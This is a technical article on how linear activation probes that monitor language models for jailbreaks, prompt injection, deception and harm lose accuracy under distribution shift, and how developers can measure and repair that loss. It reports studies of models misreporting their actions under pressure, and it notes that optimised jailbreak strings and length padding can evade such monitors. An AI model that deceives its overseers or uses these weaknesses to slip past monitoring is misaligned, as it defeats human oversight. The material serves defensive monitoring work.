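*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) shows that measured distance is also an unreliable guide to lost accuracy in models for tabular data. Its shift test detected changes both when accuracy barely moved and when it fell substantially. Accuracy depends only on how the shift changes the share of inputs the model misclassifies, so reshuffling the inputs it classifies correctly makes no difference, however large the measured distance. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) makes a similar point about replacing the model instead of the text.

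A small distance doesn't guarantee that the probe is safe to use either. In a concept shift, such as when security students ask the same questions as attackers, every measure so far could be near zero while most of the probe's flags were wrong, so detecting the shift requires labels.

With labels, a developer can measure a more relevant quantity. Let u be the difference between the class means in training and u′ the same difference in deployment. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) analyses a probe that learns to tell squares from circles on red shapes and then has to do so on blue ones. When the probe's weight vector is u scaled to length 1, the distance between the deployment class means along it is

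α·‖u′‖,

where α is the cosine of the angle between u and u′. At α = 1 the probe keeps the full separation, at 0 it keeps none, and below 0 it ranks the classes backwards. This cosine is hard to estimate from a few dozen texts, because noise in thousands of dimensions pulls it towards zero.

Without labels, the most useful check is probably to compare the probe's scores on the two sets. A histogram of scores leaves out any shift in the activations that can't affect the probe. If scores rise, though, it can't show whether harmless texts look different or more texts are harmful.

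### Three scores that separate the causes

A developer who has labelled deployment texts can compare three results, using the same layer and pooling rule for each. The numbers here are examples.

| Probe trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Training distribution | Held-out texts from the training distribution | 0.95 |
| Training distribution | Deployment texts | 0.75 |
| Deployment texts | Other deployment texts | 0.90 |

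The total drop is 0.20. A probe trained on deployment data recovers 0.15 of it, so the deployment activations contain a usable signal that the original probe misses. Better training data might remove this part of the drop, which is a transfer loss. The remaining 0.05 is probably due to a harder task or a weaker signal in deployment, and new training data are less likely to recover it.

The split is only as reliable as the target-trained probe. If that probe has too few training examples, its AUROC will be too low, and some of the transfer loss will be mistaken for a weaker signal. A developer can check for this by training the probe on a quarter, half and all of the data to see whether the AUROC is still rising. Its AUROC can also be too high if the probe learns a confound in the deployment data, such as length. The result applies only to the pooling rule the probe uses, since a mean-pooled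 probe might detect almost nothing in a million-token prompt even after training on such prompts.

*Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* (2026) uses this design on models that control robots from images and instructions. Its probes predict quantities such as an object's position. Their score is R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the mean, and negative for anything worse. The transferred probe did worst of the three in 96.6% of comparisons for one quantity and 92.9% for object position. For object position, its median R² was about −1.3 in one set of activations and −3.3 in another. Probes trained on the new data recovered part of the loss in most cases, so the activations often still contained the information, but the old weights couldn't be used to extract it. Stacey and colleagues found the same for answer correctness.

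### Ranking failure and threshold failure

In a ranking failure, the probe no longer scores positives above negatives, so AUROC falls and no single threshold can restore its performance. A threshold failure occurs when the probe still ranks positives above negatives but the scores have moved relative to the old threshold.

Suppose scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is 0 for negatives and 3 for positives. The developer sets the threshold at 2.33 for a 1% false positive rate. The table shows what happens if a shift adds the same amount to every score.

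| Added to every score | AUROC | False positive rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.983 | 0.04% | 37% |
| 0 | 0.983 | 1% | 75% |
| +1 | 0.983 | 9% | 95% |
| +2 | 0.983 | 37% | 99.6% |

A shift of two standard deviations makes the probe flag more than a third of harmless texts, but moving the threshold by the same amount fully corrects for the shift.

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, measured a threshold failure in detectors of jailbreaks, prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. For one detector, a logistic regression on activations, they set the threshold at the 95th percentile of its scores on 200 harmless prompts from Dolly, a curated instruction set. This should give a false positive rate of 5%, but on harmless prompts from real users in the ToxicChat collection, the rate for Llama-2 was 19.8%. With 200 prompts, chance would typically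 move the rate by about 1.5 points, so most of the increase came from the change of source. A more elaborate detector had rates between 11.6% and 27.2% on four models.

The share of scores above a fixed threshold can rise or fall when the source of the text changes. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) set a probe's threshold so that 10% of scores on general text from the Pile, a large public collection, were above it. At the same threshold, the share was 12.7% on chat instructions and 3.8% on answers with many numbers. These are not false positive rates, because the texts had no labels for the property.

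A single threshold may not suit several sources. *Latent Undertow* (2026) held out each of 29 datasets in turn and tested probes on it. A small neural network's AUROC averaged 0.844 within individual datasets but was 0.747 when scores from all the datasets were ranked together. A mean-pooled linear probe had an AUROC of 0.845 on the combined ranking. The network ranked texts well within a dataset, but its scores weren't comparable across datasets. In a similar test of malicious-prompt classifiers, *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) found that the best common threshold was 0.01, far from the usual 0.5.

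To reset a threshold, a developer only needs negative deployment texts. The new threshold for a 1% false positive rate is the 99th percentile of their scores. If positives are very rare, unlabelled traffic works almost as well. When one text in a thousand is positive, a threshold that flags 1% of all traffic has a false positive rate between 0.9% and 1%. But this doesn't measure how many positives the probe still catches. After Tehabsim and colleagues recalibrated their detectors on real prompts, the detectors had a high AUROC but a low detection rate on some kinds of jailbreak.

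### A near-perfect AUROC with few detections

In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave language models everyday tasks in simulated apps, such as returning a purchase, under pressure that might lead a model to misreport what it had done. Another model judged whether the reports matched the record. To train the probes, the researchers ran these transcripts and some synthetic dialogues through the open model GLM-4.7-Flash and fitted logistic regressions to its activations. A transcript's score is the highest score among its tokens.

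On transcripts from Google's Gemini, the probe for explicit false claims had an AUROC of 0.979. The next table gives the share of the 37 deceptive transcripts it caught at three thresholds, with 95% confidence intervals.

| False positive rate per neutral turn | Deceptive transcripts caught | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% | 9% to 34% |
| 2% | 56.8% | 41% to 71% |
| 5% | 100% | 91% to 100% |

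Most of the deceptive transcripts score just below the strictest threshold, so a small shift in scores could change the detection rate substantially. A combined detector for false claims, omissions and evasive wording had an AUROC of 0.943 but caught only 35.9% of its 39 positives at the 2% setting.

The two columns also use different units, since the false positive rate is per turn and detection is per transcript. Transcripts average 16 turns, so a 2% rate per turn would flag 28% of honest transcripts if false alarms on different turns were independent. The real figure must be much lower, because an AUROC of 0.979 means that only 2.1% of pairs of a positive and an honest transcript are ranked in the wrong order. At the 2% setting the probe missed 16 of the 37 positives, and every honest transcript above the threshold ranks higher than all 16, so at most about 5% of honest transcripts can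 be above it.

### Length bands and single changes

A single error rate for all deployment texts can hide a failure on the long ones. If 90% of texts are short, with a false positive rate of 1%, and 10% are long, with a rate of 20%, the overall rate is 2.9%. A developer should report AUROC for each band of lengths, along with the false positive rate and detection rate at the threshold the deployed probe will use. The length of the longest training text is a natural boundary between bands.

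Calculating AUROC within each band also distinguishes ranking problems from threshold problems. Suppose the normal distributions above describe short texts, and long texts have the same distributions with 2 added to every score. With equal numbers of short and long texts, the AUROC is 0.983 within each band but 0.93 for both together, because many long negatives outrank short positives. If most positives are long, the pooled AUROC can be higher than in either band, because length helps separate the classes.

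Bands show where the probe fails but not why, because longer texts often also come from different sources. To separate the causes, a developer can keep the probe fixed and change one property of the test texts at a time. *Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) did this with a synthetic task. Each prompt pairs eight names with eight obligations, adds distracting text, and asks for one person's obligation. A probe reads the right answer from the activations, and if it disagrees with the model's answer, that is taken as a warning of an error. The table shows how much this warning improved AUROC over the model's own confidence.

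| Change to the test prompts | Mean of six models | OLMoE-1B-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.120 | +0.018 |
| New names and obligations | +0.110 | +0.039 |
| New distracting prose | +0.104 | +0.032 |
| New level of interference | +0.086 | +0.085 |
| New names, obligations and prose | +0.074 | −0.081 |
| New level of interference and prose | +0.073 | −0.149 |

For OLMoE, each change was harmless alone, but both combinations made the probe's warning worse than the model's confidence. For the other five models, the probe's average advantage over confidence was +0.105 and +0.118 on the two combinations, within the range of their results for single changes. Tests of single changes can therefore miss a failure that only occurs when changes combine. A steady advantage also doesn't prove that the probe's AUROC was steady, because the model's confidence can get better or worse after a shift.

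Four test sets are enough to check for a combined effect of length and source. Suppose the AUROC is 0.95 on short synthetic texts, 0.90 on long synthetic texts, 0.88 on short real texts and 0.70 on long real texts. Changing length alone lowers the AUROC by 0.05 and changing source alone lowers it by 0.07, but changing both lowers it by 0.25, which is 0.13 more than the sum of the separate drops.

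It is hard to change only one property of a text. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), removing the numbers that labelled each sentence lowered the accuracy of fixed probes from 21–29% to 11–12%. Removing them changed the format, but it also shortened the text and moved every later token, so any of these changes could have contributed to the drop. Replacing the numbers with neutral text of the same length would help separate the effect of format from the effects of length and position. Similarly, shortening a real text may remove the passage that made it a positive example.

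### How many labelled texts are enough?

If a developer labels n independent texts, an estimated error rate p has a 95% confidence interval of roughly

p ± 1.96·√(p(1 − p)/n).

Solving for n gives the number of texts needed for a given precision.

| Rate to estimate | Margin | Labelled texts needed |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate near 1% | ±0.5 points | 1,521 negatives |
| False positive rate near 5% | ±1 point | 1,825 negatives |
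| Detection rate near 50% | ±10 points | 96 positives |
| Detection rate near 50% | ±5 points | 384 positives |

Fewer negatives are enough to rule out a very high false positive rate. If the probe flags none of 300 negatives, the rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. Ravulapalli and colleagues required at least 30 cases before reporting a probe's accuracy on the model's errors. With 30 cases and an accuracy of 50%, the standard error is 0.091, so the 95% margin is about 18 points either way. That may be acceptable in research that averages over many models, but it is too wide for choosing a monitor's threshold.

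AUROC needs fewer labels. With 100 positives and 100 negatives, a standard approximation gives a margin of about ±0.07 at an AUROC of 0.75 and ±0.04 at 0.90. In the three-score example, these 200 texts would be enough to establish the transfer loss of 0.15, but not the remaining difference of 0.05. If the training-distribution test set were the same size, the interval for that difference would run from about 0 to 0.10. The target-trained probe also needs texts to train on, although cross-validation lets a developer use each text for both training and testing.

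These numbers apply to each length band separately, and the main difficulty is finding enough positives. If one text in a thousand is positive, finding 100 of them by random sampling means labelling about 100,000 texts. A developer can instead label a larger share of the high-scoring texts and weight each text by the inverse of its chance of selection. But the sample will then contain few of the positives that the probe misses, and each will have a large weight, so the estimate of the detection rate stays uncertain.

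Texts from the same user or template aren't independent either. With m texts per user and a correlation of ρ between their errors, n texts give about as much information as n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. At ρ = 0.2, 1,000 texts from 100 users are equivalent to about 357 independent texts, so it's usually better to add users than to collect more texts from each one.

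## How can training data be matched to the text the probe will meet?

Developers can match training data in two ways. They can give positive and negative examples the same mix of lengths and sources, so that the probe cannot use length or source to predict the label. They can also make long texts, or texts from a given source, as common in training as they will be in deployment. A training set can often do both. For example, if 30% of deployment texts are long, the developer can make 30% of the positives and 30% of the negatives long. The two goals conflict when length predicts the label in deployment.

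### When length is a real clue

Suppose 80% of the harmful texts in deployment are long, compared with 30% of the harmless ones. Classifying texts by length alone would then give an AUROC of 0.75. A probe trained on a representative sample of this traffic would learn to use length, which would make it more accurate. Balancing length across the two classes in the training data removes this information.

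A developer can train the probe on classes balanced for length and then add the link between length and harm back to its scores. If 80% of harmful texts and 30% of harmless texts are long, then by Bayes' rule, being long multiplies the odds that a text is harmful by 0.8/0.3, or 2.7, and being short multiplies them by 0.2/0.7, or 0.29. The developer therefore adds ln(0.8/0.3) = 0.98 to the score of every long text and subtracts 1.25 from the score of every short one. This works only if the probe's scores are accurate log-odds at each length. But the correction is easy to inspect, and if the traffic changes, the developer updates two numbers instead of retraining.

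A monitor meant to catch attackers is probably better without the correction. With it, an attacker who shortens a request would lower the request's score by 2.2 without making it less harmful.

Balanced classes can share any distribution of lengths, and the deployment distribution isn't always the best choice. For example, if only one deployment text in a thousand is harmful, and 80% of harmful texts are long compared with about 30% of all texts, it would make sense for more than 30% of the training texts in both classes to be long.

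### Histogram matching

Histogram matching balances lengths by resampling. It takes four steps:

1. Count each text's tokens with the monitored model's tokenizer and divide the range into bins. Narrow bins match lengths more closely but leave fewer texts in each.
2. Count the positives and the negatives in every bin.
3. Draw the same number of positives and negatives at random from each bin. The smaller class sets the limit.
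4. Train a length-only baseline on the resampled texts. Its AUROC on held-out texts should be close to 0.5.

The table shows this applied to 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless texts. In the last column, the result must also match the deployment distribution of 20% short, 30% medium and 50% long texts.

| Length | Harmful | Harmless | Kept per class | Kept per class, deployment lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
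| Under 100 tokens | 100 | 700 | 100 | 20 |
| 100 to 1,000 tokens | 300 | 250 | 250 | 30 |
| Over 1,000 tokens | 600 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 | 400 | 100 |

Before matching, the length bin alone predicts the label with an AUROC of 0.87. After matching, it does no better than chance, but the classes may still differ in length within a bin. The harmful texts in the top bin might average 5,000 tokens and the harmless ones 1,500, so the baseline in step 4 should use exact token counts. Using a small decision tree for the baseline also helps, because a logistic regression on the token count detects only whether one class tends to be longer. It would miss the difference if all the harmful texts were of medium length and the harmless ones were either very short or very long.

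Devbunova divided the benchmark questions into 30 bins by length, with boundaries set at percentiles, and drew an equal number of chat prompts for each bin. She measured length in characters, a rough substitute for tokens because the number of characters per token varies between kinds of text. As the earlier results showed, matching the lengths did nothing to stop the probe from relying on format.

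Matching can also discard most of the data. *Beyond Fixed Directions*, a 2026 paper on reasoning and memorisation, compared maths problems with factual questions, and length alone predicted the label very strongly. Pairing each maths problem with a factual question of nearly the same length left only 20 usable examples. Sampling texts more than once would keep the number of examples up, but copies add no information, and all copies of a text must stay on the same side of the train-test split.

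Training data can be balanced by source instead of by length bin, with each source contributing equal numbers of positives and negatives. If a source has only one class, the developer has to create the missing examples. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) does this for probes that detect prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads. For each attack, the training set also includes a harmless request in the same position and with the same formatting. It also includes every step of the runs without an attack, so that position doesn't predict the label, and plain-text versions of the formatted attacks, so that formatting doesn't either.

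### Importance weighting

Importance weighting keeps every training text but changes how much each one counts. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, gave each example the weight

w(x) = q(x)/p(x),

where p(x) is how common an input is in training and q(x) how common it is in deployment. The weighted training loss then has the same average as the loss in deployment:

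Σ p(x)·w(x)·loss(x) = Σ q(x)·loss(x).

Weighting the training texts to match deployment is valid under covariate shift, when the same input has the same chance of being positive in training and deployment. If the weights depend only on length, the texts within each length bin must also be alike in both.

Suppose 70% of 1,000 training texts are short, 25% medium and 5% long, while deployment has the same 20/30/50 split as before.

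| Length | Training texts | Share in deployment | Weight of each text | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 700 | 20% | 0.29 | 200 |
| Medium | 250 | 30% | 1.2 | 300 |
| Long | 50 | 50% | 10 | 500 |

Half the total weight now falls on 50 texts, and a single mislabelled long text does as much damage as 35 mislabelled short ones. The effective sample size measures this loss of precision:

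(Σw)²/Σw² = 1,000²/5,417 ≈ 185.

So the 1,000 weighted texts are worth about as much as 185 texts from the deployment distribution. Adding 1,000 more short texts and recomputing the weights raises this number by only about 1. Adding 50 long texts raises it to 343.

A developer can make the weights less extreme by raising them to a power λ between 0 and 1. *Information Geometrically Generalized Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2023) also credits this variant to Shimodaira. With λ = 0.5, the effective sample size in the example rises to 650, but long texts get only 20% of the total weight instead of 50%. The estimate becomes less noisy, but the weighted training data matches the deployment distribution less closely.

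Weighting the training texts can account for differences in source as well as length. The classifier from the two-sample test can supply the weights. If it gives a text probability c of coming from deployment, the text's weight is c/(1 − c). *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025) proves that a good enough classifier gives usable weights once the developer caps the largest ones. But when the classifier separates the two sources almost perfectly, c is near 0 for almost every training text, and the few exceptions get nearly all the weight. *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2020) found in its experiments that weighting on many features could fail even with the true weights, because the effective sample size was so small. Selecting fewer features tended to help. This is a reason to base a probe's training weights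 on a few length bins rather than the whole activation.

Importance weighting may also have almost no effect on a probe. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that when a neural network could separate the training classes perfectly, the effect of the importance weights faded as training continued. Penalizing large network weights restored part of the effect. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reports the same fading for simple models on data that a straight boundary can separate. On such data, training ends at the boundary with the widest margin, whatever the importance weights.

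A probe can usually separate its training texts perfectly, so the effect of importance weighting in logistic regression depends on the regularization penalty, which makes it hard to control. The effect is easier to control in a mass-mean probe because the weights directly change the average activation of each class.

Weighting the training texts cannot make up for lengths that are absent from them. If every training text has fewer than 1,000 tokens and half of the deployment texts have more, then p(x) is zero for that half and the weight q(x)/p(x) is undefined. The weighted loss covers only texts under 1,000 tokens, however large the weights, so the developer needs to add longer texts to the training data.

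### Where longer texts can come from

Each way of changing a text's length leaves its own artefact, which becomes a new confound if it affects one class more than the other.

| Method | Artefact | Risk to the label |
|---|---|---|
| Cropping long texts | Texts that begin or end in mid-sentence | The crop may omit the passage that decides the label |
| Padding short texts | Filler unlike anything users write | Usually small |
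| Embedding short texts in long ones | A seam, often with a change of topic | The surrounding text may be harmful or change the meaning |
| Generating longer text | The generator's style and a narrow range of lengths | New passages may contradict the label |
| Labelling deployment texts | None from editing, but the selection may be uneven | Annotators may miss a short passage |

Cropping can only make texts shorter, so it is useful when the texts in one class are too long. The label stays correct if it describes a property of the whole text, such as its language, but it may become wrong if it depends on one passage. If a text of 10,000 tokens has a 50-token harmful request near the middle, a random crop of 1,000 tokens contains the whole request only about 11% of the time, and most of the remaining crops are harmless texts with a harmful label. Cropping can also leave a harmless label on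 a text that looks like an attack. For example, a request for exploit code may be harmless because the opening pages describe a security course, and a crop may omit those pages. The developer should crop around the deciding passage when its location is known, and otherwise relabel the crops.

Padding leaves the original text intact, but the filler can greatly change the activations, as it did in Nyoma's experiment. Even if both classes get the same filler, the probe learns from long texts full of meaningless words, which may not help it on long documents from users.

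Embedding short examples in long texts gives more realistic results. *LongGuard* describes a careful way to do this for testing guard models. The researchers first ran every Wikipedia passage through several guard models and discarded any passage that at least one model marked unsafe. They made long texts from the remaining passages and inserted short examples from 17 safety benchmarks at the start, at the end, or at one of three points in between. Some of the surrounding text was random, and some was related to the example. The finished test set had 30,400 samples.

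The developer should embed harmful and harmless training examples in other text in the same way, or the probe may learn to detect the boundary between the example and the text around it. Deployment documents would be better surrounding text than Wikipedia because their style matches what the probe will meet. If only one in a thousand of these documents is harmful, treating them all as harmless mislabels about 0.1% of the negatives. Embedding puts all the evidence in one place, so it can't teach a probe to detect a purpose that emerges gradually.

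A language model can also write the surrounding text. *MINE* (2026), a paper on defences against prompt injection, begins with 900 short passages. A model expanded the text before and after a target sentence to between 1,500 and 2,000 words each, keeping to the same topic. The 694 passages that passed every step had 3,376 to 4,734 words, with an average of 4,032. This method avoids an abrupt change of topic and produces a short and a long version of each example. However, the expanded passages fill only one length bin, and the passages that failed may differ from those that passed.

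Real deployment texts have none of these artefacts, and as few as 32 of them improved the high-stakes probes in an earlier experiment, but positive examples are hard to find. Training on very long texts takes a lot of compute with any of these methods, so Kramár and colleagues changed the pooling rule instead.

### How many examples, and of which kinds?

The number of synthetic examples a probe needs depends on how well training on one kind of text transfers to another. In October 2026, Checkervarty compared probes for three concepts: whether a situation is high-stakes, whether a reply could harm a person, and whether a reply follows the user's instruction. The 14 test datasets contained 6,462 conversations. Four language models each wrote training sets from two prompts. The general prompt gave only the concept and one example, while the detailed prompt also described the kinds of conversation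 in the test datasets. Checkervarty trained the probes on 10 to 590 examples, using eight random samples of the examples at most training-set sizes.

The table gives the AUROC for Gemma 3 27B, averaged over the four generators.

| Concept | General prompt, 80 examples | General prompt, 590 examples | Detailed prompt, 80 examples | Detailed prompt, 590 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situation | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
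| Harmful reply | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Reply follows instruction | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

For high-stakes situations, 80 examples that resembled the test data worked better than 590 that didn't. For instruction following, the two kinds of examples worked about equally well. The detailed prompt made no difference for harmful replies, perhaps because the general prompt already produced suitable examples.

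Checkervarty wrote the detailed prompt knowing exactly how the test datasets were made, so a team that has to describe its own traffic from a sample will probably gain less from writing such a prompt.

Checkervarty measured the half-gain size, the number of examples at which a probe has made half of its eventual improvement, to explain why instruction following needs more data. When the training examples were of the same kind as the test dataset, the median was 11 for instruction following and 7 for the other two concepts. When the training set mixed all the kinds, the median was 117 for instruction following, 18 for harmful replies and 8 for high-stakes situations. So a single kind of instruction-following example isn't much harder to learn than a single kind for the other concepts, but training on one kind, such as unjustified refusals, helps little with another, such as answers that contradict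 a supplied document.

A team can estimate this before it has seen any traffic. It lists the K kinds of text that the concept covers, generates examples of each, trains a probe on one kind, and measures its AUROC on the others. If the typical AUROC is T, Checkervarty's rule says that a mixed set needs

R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

times as many examples as a set of the right kind alone. If T = 1, any kind will do and R = 1. If T = 0.5, which is chance, the other kinds are useless and R = K.

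When Checkervarty used real examples, the rule was within a factor of two of the measured value for 12 of the 14 datasets, but with generated examples it was that close for only 8 of 13. For instruction following, T was 0.80 on generated examples and 0.59 on real ones. With six kinds, the generated examples give R = 3, while the measured median was 6.3. The kinds may seem more alike when the same model writes them all, so a team that has only generated text should plan for more than the rule suggests.

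Training on more varied sources didn't always help. Combining small sets from all four generators improved the high-stakes probes, made little difference for harmful replies, and did worse than the best single generator on four of the six instruction datasets. Rebalancing the mix of conversation formats in 43 other training sets changed the AUROC by 0.002, within the margin of error. Format probably predicted little about the label in those sets even before rebalancing, because they came from a search for conversations the probe misclassified, and each of these was paired with a slightly edited example of the opposite class. Balancing may still help when format does predict the label.

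No conversation exceeded 1,024 tokens, so these numbers apply only to how many kinds of short text to collect. It is reasonable to treat very long text as one more kind, but nobody has tested whether the rule works for length.

### When positives are scarce

Deployment often supplies thousands of harmless texts and only a few harmful ones. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested whether the extra harmless texts are useful. The paper was released in October 2026, but a workshop version appeared in September 2025.

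They trained probes on Gemma 2 9B to detect spam in the Enron email collection, and on Llama-3.3-70B to detect dishonest answers in the MASK benchmark. For each task, one training set combined the positives with all the negatives, 1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty. The other had equal numbers of both classes. For the linear probes, they weighted the loss so that both classes counted equally. The table shows how much the extra negatives changed the average results of the five best probes.

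| Test set | AUROC, 1–10 positives | Detection at 1% false positives, 1–10 positives | AUROC, 50–150 positives | Detection at 1% false positives, 50–150 positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails | +0.045 | +9.3 points | 0.000 | +1.5 points |
| MASK | +0.055 | +3.4 points | +0.007 | +4.1 points |
| SMS spam, trained on Enron | +0.012 | −3.1 points | −0.011 | −5.9 points |

With ten or fewer positives in the training set, adding negatives clearly helped on new emails from the same dataset. It did not reliably help on text messages, which differ from emails in both length and source. The added negatives were harmless emails, so they gave the probe no examples of harmless text messages.

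Tyagi and Heimersheim also had GPT-4o-mini write more spam from the few real examples. For the five best probes, doubling the number of positives this way worked best, raising AUROC by 0.026 and detection by 10.4 points, about as much as doubling the real examples. Multiplying the positives by 10 or 20 made results worse on average, especially when there were very few real examples. Some of the generated emails were very similar to each other, and the probes may have begun to learn the generator's style.

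These experiments took both classes from the same collection. A team with synthetic positives and thousands of real negatives faces a greater risk, because adding those negatives to the training data makes a text's source a perfect predictor of its label. The team should first put real text in both classes, either by labelling real positives or by embedding synthetic ones in real documents. It can still use the leftover negatives to set the threshold.

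### Resetting the threshold

A new threshold is the cheapest repair, since it needs only harmless deployment texts and no retraining.

The earlier results from Tehabsim and colleagues showed that a threshold set on curated prompts can transfer badly to real users, partly because Dolly, the source of those prompts, had also supplied some of the probe's training negatives, so its prompts got unusually low scores. Setting the threshold on about 1,000 prompts from real users brought the false positive rate back to about 5% or less, but the probe then detected fewer attacks. The next table gives the average detection rate of their linear probe over 12 kinds of jailbreak.

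| Model | False positives, curated threshold | Detected, curated threshold | Detected, real-user threshold (5%) | Detected, real-user threshold (1%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% | 36.3% |
| Llama-3 | 12.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% | 41.6% |
| Mistral | 16.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% | 28.6% |
| Vicuna | 16.4% | 76.5% | 40.3% | 18.8% |

The high detection rates at the curated threshold depended on far more false alarms than the developer intended. Resetting the threshold shows the probe's real performance but can't improve how well it ranks attacks above harmless prompts. For jailbreaks that add an optimised string of characters to the prompt, the probe on Llama-3 had an AUROC of 0.59 and caught none of the attacks when the threshold allowed 5% false alarms. On Llama-2, the AUROC was 0.88, but the probe caught only 0.2% at the same false-alarm rate. Most of those attacks scored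 above most harmless prompts, but almost none scored as high as the top 5% of harmless prompts.

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives the minimum number of harmless texts for a threshold. To be 95% confident that the false positive rate is at most α, a developer needs at least

m = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − α)

independent negatives, which is 59 for a 5% rate and 299 for 1%. With exactly that many, the threshold has to be their highest score. This is cautious, since on average only 1 in 60 new harmless texts would exceed the highest of 59 scores. More negatives allow a lower threshold and so a higher detection rate. In one of Gao's experiments there were only 23 independent negatives, too few even for a 10% rate, so the method set no threshold at all.

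The guarantee holds only if later texts come from the same distribution. In another experiment, Gao set thresholds for a 10% false alarm rate, but the actual rates on the test set were 18.7% and 20.0%.

Unlabelled traffic can replace harmless texts only while positives are rare. Suppose attacks rise to 2% of traffic and the probe scores every attack above every harmless text. A threshold that flags the top 1% of traffic would still miss half the attacks.

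Separate thresholds for each length band can correct for scores that rise with length, as they do under maximum pooling. Each band needs its own set of negatives, so a 1% false positive rate in four bands takes at least 1,196 negatives in total. Attackers might also pad a request until it falls into a band with a higher threshold.

### From short synthetic examples to long real text

A team that has a short synthetic training set and a stream of long real texts could proceed in this order:

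1. Take a random sample of real texts, count their tokens, and find what share is longer than the longest synthetic example.
2. Set aside real texts for the final test and label them, aiming for 100 positives and 100 negatives in each length band. Keep all texts from one user on the same side of the split. If positives are rare, label more of the high-scoring texts and correct for the uneven sampling.
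3. Label a second, smaller set for development and run the existing probe on it. If the AUROC is acceptable in every band, skip to step 9.
4. If the AUROC falls mainly on long texts, try a pooling rule that resists dilution before paying for long training data.
5. List the kinds of text in the real sample and generate matched positives and negatives of each kind. Start with a few dozen per kind and add more where transfer between kinds is poor.
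6. Embed examples from both classes in real long documents, at varied positions and with the same distribution of lengths in each class. Add labelled real texts from both classes if there are enough.
7. Match the length histograms, then train one baseline on length alone and another on source alone. If either predicts the label, fix the data before training the probe.
8. Train the probe, and choose its layer, pooling rule and penalty on the development set. If its AUROC is still low, train a probe on labelled real texts only. If that one fails too, and had enough examples, more synthetic data is unlikely to help.
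9. Set the threshold on new harmless texts from deployment, with at least 299 independent ones per band for a 1% false positive rate.
10. Measure the false positive and detection rates on the final test set, separately for each band and each important kind of positive.
11. Check the threshold again on recent harmless texts at regular intervals, and whenever the product or its users change.
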